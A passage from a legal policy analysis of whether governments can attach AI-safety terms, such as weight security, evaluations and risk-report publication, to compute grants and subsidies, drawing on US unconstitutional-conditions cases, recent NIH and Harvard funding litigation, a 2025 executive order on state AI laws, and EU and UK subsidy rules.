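Grant-making agencies can often add their own terms, but courts recently blocked one that NIH tried to impose. NIH pays universities for overhead, such as buildings and administration, at rates negotiated with each institution. In February 2025, it announced a cap of 15%. A university with $100 million of direct research costs and a negotiated rate of 50% would have received $15 million for overhead instead of $50 million. On January 5, 2026, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld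 a permanent ban on the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*. JD Supra's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* explains that the cap conflicted with the health department's own grant regulations and with a clause Congress had put in the agency's spending law.

In another 2025 case, a federal judge in Rhode Island stopped the Transportation Department from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement as a condition of transportation funding. Congress had not authorized the condition, and it had little to do with roads. A requirement to test models trained on public computers would be much easier to connect to the purpose of a compute grant, but the agency would still need to find support for it in the program's statute.

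### Harvard's lawsuit and the choice of court

In April 2025 the Trump administration sent Harvard demands about its governance and academic practices. Harvard refused, and the government froze more than $2.2 billion in research grants, according to ACE (2026), an association of universities that supports Harvard in the case. In September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation and ordered the government to restore the money. The government had cited antisemitism on campus to justify the cuts. Casey and Thanawala (2026) report in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* that the judge found little connection between the research and antisemitism.

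The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on October 5, 2026, and the case appears to be pending. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes three skeptical judges. The government's lawyer told them that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that a dispute over grant payments belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation rather than a refund. Harvard University (2026) also argues in its brief that the freeze imposed unconstitutional conditions based on viewpoint.

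Harvard won on a second ground. Title VI, the civil rights law that the government said Harvard had violated, requires an agency to follow set procedures before it cuts off money. Judge Sandra Lynch observed at the hearing that there had been no investigation and no findings. An agency that wanted to withdraw support from an AI developer would have a stronger legal case if it had written the safety term into the award, investigated the breach and recorded its findings.

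Which court hears a challenge matters to developers too. In August 2025 the Supreme Court temporarily allowed NIH's termination of hundreds of grants on subjects the administration disfavored, but left in place a ruling against the policy behind the terminations. The First Circuit heard the appeal in January 2026, according to ACLU's *Federal Appeals Court Hears Case Challenging NIH Grant Terminations* (2026). The First Circuit drew the same distinction in the overhead case. According to JD Supra's summary, challenges to an agency-wide policy go to an ordinary district court, while claims for money withheld under a particular grant go to the Court of Federal Claims.

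Before applying, a developer that objected to a safety term in a program's general rules could therefore ask a district court to block it. If it accepted the term and then lost its computing time after a disputed audit, it might have to seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally can't order an agency to resume a grant. A payment two years later would do little for a developer that lost its chips in the middle of a training run, so the threat of withdrawal is stronger whether or not the agency's reasons are good.

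The government's lawyer also relied on wording that he said let it end Harvard's grants "for any policy reason". If the courts accept that argument, an agency could stop funding an unsafe developer without proving the developer had broken a term. A later administration could use the same wording against a careful developer it disliked.

### Five cases on unconstitutional conditions

Courts can still strike down a condition that Congress has clearly authorized under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which bars the government from using a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right. Most of the leading cases concern speech, and the oldest of the five below involved a tax break.

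California gave veterans a small property tax exemption but required them to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. Lawrence Speiser, a Second World War veteran, refused. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for him, reasoning that denying someone a tax exemption because of his speech has the same effect as fining him for it. California's procedure was unconstitutional because it made taxpayers prove that their speech was lawful, and those unsure they could do so would avoid saying things they had a right to say.

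In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), by contrast, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a limit on lobbying by charities, under which a nonprofit that wanted to lobby Congress about taxes had been refused charitable status. The Court described tax exemptions and deductible gifts as subsidies, similar to cash grants, and held that Congress need not pay for lobbying. The group could still lobby through a separate affiliate that received no deductible gifts.

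In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), doctors and clinics challenged rules that barred projects funded by a federal family planning program from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to four, because they applied to the funded project and not to the organization running it. A clinic could still offer abortion counseling with other money if it kept that work separate.

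*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned law schools that restricted military recruiters in protest at the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Under a federal law, a university would lose funding from several federal departments if any part of the university gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Court upheld the law without dissent, reasoning that Congress could have required equal access directly and so could also make it a condition of funding. The law regulated the schools' conduct and left them free to criticize the policy.

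In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to two, Congress's requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups feared the policy would make it harder to work with the people most at risk. The Court held that Congress could stop the groups from spending the grants on promoting prostitution, but could not make them state a belief as their own, because that would also bind them when they used private money.

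The cases distinguish terms that define what a program pays for from terms that control what a recipient says elsewhere. If a startup receives a million free chip-hours to train one model, the program can probably require a published report on that model, because the report is part of the work it is paying for. It could not require the startup to announce that it supports a ban on larger models. A duty to publish risk reports on all the startup's models, including those it trained with its own money, falls between the two, and the Court acknowledged in 2013 that the line is hard to draw.

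This distinction protects constitutional rights, and a company has no constitutional right to leave its servers unsecured or to expand a factory in China. So although the chip program's limits on expansion cover a recipient's whole corporate group, they don't raise the problem that got the prostitution pledge struck down.

The dispute over whether tax rules are subsidies also bears on which conditions the government can attach to them. If a tax break is a subsidy, as in *Regan*, the government may decline to pay for certain activities. If immediate expensing is just the correct way to measure profit, denying it to a company that won't publish its findings looks more like the penalty in *Speiser*. A speech-related condition on the research credit would therefore be easier to defend than one on expensing.

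### Security, evaluation and publication

The ratings below are estimates based on those cases.

| Safety term | Legal risk if it covers only supported work | Legal risk if it covers all of a developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard for model weights | Very low | Low |
| Required evaluation | Low | Low to moderate |
| Publication of risk findings | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

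A security standard is the legally safest of the three conditions because it regulates conduct. Congress could require locks, access controls and break-in tests by ordinary law, so under *FAIR* it could also make them a condition of support. The main exception involves developers that publish their weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The claim is weaker for weights because people can't read them as they read code, but a developer could argue that publishing them also communicates something to researchers. Congress could avoid this dispute by applying the standard only to weights that a developer chooses to keep private.

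Running an evaluation is also mainly conduct rather than speech. The risk of a speech claim rises if the tests judge a model's political opinions, because the developer could argue, as Harvard does, that the government was favoring one viewpoint. Tests of whether a model can break into a computer network carry much less of this risk.

Developers might object that evaluations expose trade secrets. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies had to give the government safety data to register a pesticide, and the law later allowed officials to disclose much of it. The Court held that Monsanto had no claim to compensation for data it submitted knowing that officials might disclose it, but might have one for data it submitted while the law promised secrecy. CAISI should therefore state what it will keep confidential before a developer hands anything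 over.

Compulsory publication is riskier because the First Amendment also protects the choice not to speak. Courts are lenient when a seller has to add plain facts to an advertisement, but a risk report goes beyond facts such as "the model solved 14 of 20 hacking tasks" to judge whether the model creates an unacceptable danger, and experts may disagree about that. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects like hate speech and extremism, because it thought the law forced companies to express views on controversial questions. A developer required to publish its opinion of its own model's dangers would probably cite that ruling.

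The objection is much weaker if the condition requires developers to report only the version, the tests and the scores, and CAISI publishes its own assessment, because the government would then be giving its own opinion. Limiting the duty to models that a developer trained with public support would bring it closer to the condition upheld in *Rust*. But the public would then learn nothing from it about models trained entirely with private money, which may be the most capable ones.

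A condition that barred a developer from releasing a model without permission could face an even harder test, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a license before someone may speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court to ban a film, and prove that the ban was justified. If courts treat a model's weights or answers as speech, a government veto over releases might need similar safeguards. Under *Speiser*, the government would also have trouble defending a rule that made the developer prove its model harmless. A fixed testing period that ended regardless of the results would be easier to defend, but it couldn't stop a dangerous release.

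### Conditions on states

The federal government can also use money to influence state laws. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2 in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). A condition on states must serve the general welfare, be clear enough that states know what they are accepting, and relate to the purpose of the money. It must not require states to violate the Constitution, and the financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

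The Affordable Care Act of 2010 failed the last of these tests. It expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion could have lost all its existing Medicaid money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found this coercive. The threatened loss was over 10% of an average state's budget, compared with less than half of 1% of South Dakota's in the highway case. The Court let Congress withhold only the money for the expansion.

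On December 11, 2025, President Trump used a condition of this kind to discourage states from regulating AI. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, including laws that make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A developer might raise the same First Amendment objection to compulsory risk reports. States with onerous laws would become ineligible for part of the money left in a $42 billion broadband program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

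The order also told agencies to consider similar terms for their other discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

The broadband condition would probably not count as coercion. California was originally allotted about $1.86 billion and has accepted $1.42 billion of that to build networks. The remaining $440 million or so is less than 0.2% of the state's annual budget. If agencies attached the same condition to many other grants, the total money at stake could come much closer to the loss in *NFIB*.

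Authority is a more serious problem for the order. Congress created the program in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, so states had no notice of the condition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from the budget bill a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which was also tied to broadband money. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describe the order as a response to Congress's failure to pass such measures. The condition also has to relate to broadband. The order's drafters seem to have anticipated this objection, because the order directs officials to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the networks that the program pays for. That connection is weak for some laws, such as one on reporting safety incidents.

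The same objections would apply if a later president, acting without Congress, withheld broadband money from states that did *not* regulate AI. Congress could impose either condition if it stated it clearly, attached it to a related grant and put only a modest sum at stake.

So far the order has mainly caused delay. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, was due to publish the condition in March 2026. It postponed its guidance that month, saying it needed more time to review comments, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that there was still "no final decision" on the AI notice.

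In September NTIA opened a new round of construction grants from the roughly $21 billion that remained, and left other uses of the money to later guidance (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). It then said this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting on September 30, when senators of both parties asked NTIA to release the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). No AI condition on the money had become public by then.

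A threat that officials never turn into a formal rule is hard to challenge in court, but it may still discourage a state legislature. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal move to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

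To accept the $1.42 billion under the same broadband program, California also had to agree not to enforce its own broadband rules for 14 years against any internet provider that received some of the money. The agreement covers all of the provider's service in the state and any rules that California passes later (Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). The state took the money in November but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which bars providers from favoring some internet traffic over other traffic (Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

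A state that attached safety terms to its data center tax exemption could face similar pressure. The executive order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, but that exception covers only the legislation they were drafting and does not protect a state's grants.

### Additionality as a legal test in Europe

The United States has no general law against paying companies for what they would have done anyway, and the chip program's test applied only to that program. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, additionality is part of subsidy law.

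The EU's treaty generally prohibits state aid that favors certain companies, distorts competition and affects trade between member countries. Governments can give many kinds of aid under exemptions, but normally only if the aid has an "incentive effect", meaning it changes what the company does. Under the general exemption rules, a company must apply before work on the project begins. For a one-off research grant to a large company, the government must also check evidence that the aid will materially increase the size of the project, the spending on it or its speed. The test is easier for automatic tax relief, which only has to be in force before the work begins and leave officials no discretion over who gets it.

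Even the easier test would exclude aid resembling the American law of July 2025, to the extent that the law gave companies early deductions for research they had already done. But EU law might not treat such a deduction as aid, because the prohibition covers only selective advantages, and a tax rule open to every company in a comparable position is a general measure. Expensing for all businesses would probably be general, while an exemption like Virginia's, with its $150 million threshold, would probably be selective. European courts therefore have to decide much the same question that divides the Cato Institute from ITEP. A safety condition could complicate the answer, because a tax break limited to certified developers may look selective even if the original was general.

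Britain replaced the EU rules with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. A public authority may give a subsidy only if it considers the subsidy consistent with seven principles. Two of these are that subsidies must change the recipient's economic behavior and that they should not normally cover costs the recipient would have paid anyway.

If a developer has already decided to build a £2 billion data center in Britain, a £200 million government subsidy would be hard to reconcile with these principles, because the developer would build without it. If the government instead paid £30 million for security work that the developer had not planned, the money would change the developer's behavior. A safety condition could therefore help justify a subsidy, but only if the subsidy is roughly proportionate to the extra safety work.

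A subsidy that deserves to pass these tests adds more research than a windfall does, so the government loses more if a developer turns it down because of the safety terms.

A developer that has privately decided to build can still meet the basic EU test by applying before work starts. Requiring internal forecasts and board papers makes this harder, but the company controls those documents.

Rivals can also challenge subsidies. In Britain, an interested party can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review a subsidy, and in the EU a company may have to repay unlawful aid with interest. Outsiders have fewer options in the United States. When Ohio taxpayers challenged a state tax credit for a Jeep factory in *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006), the Supreme Court held that they could not sue in federal court, because any effect on their own taxes was too speculative.
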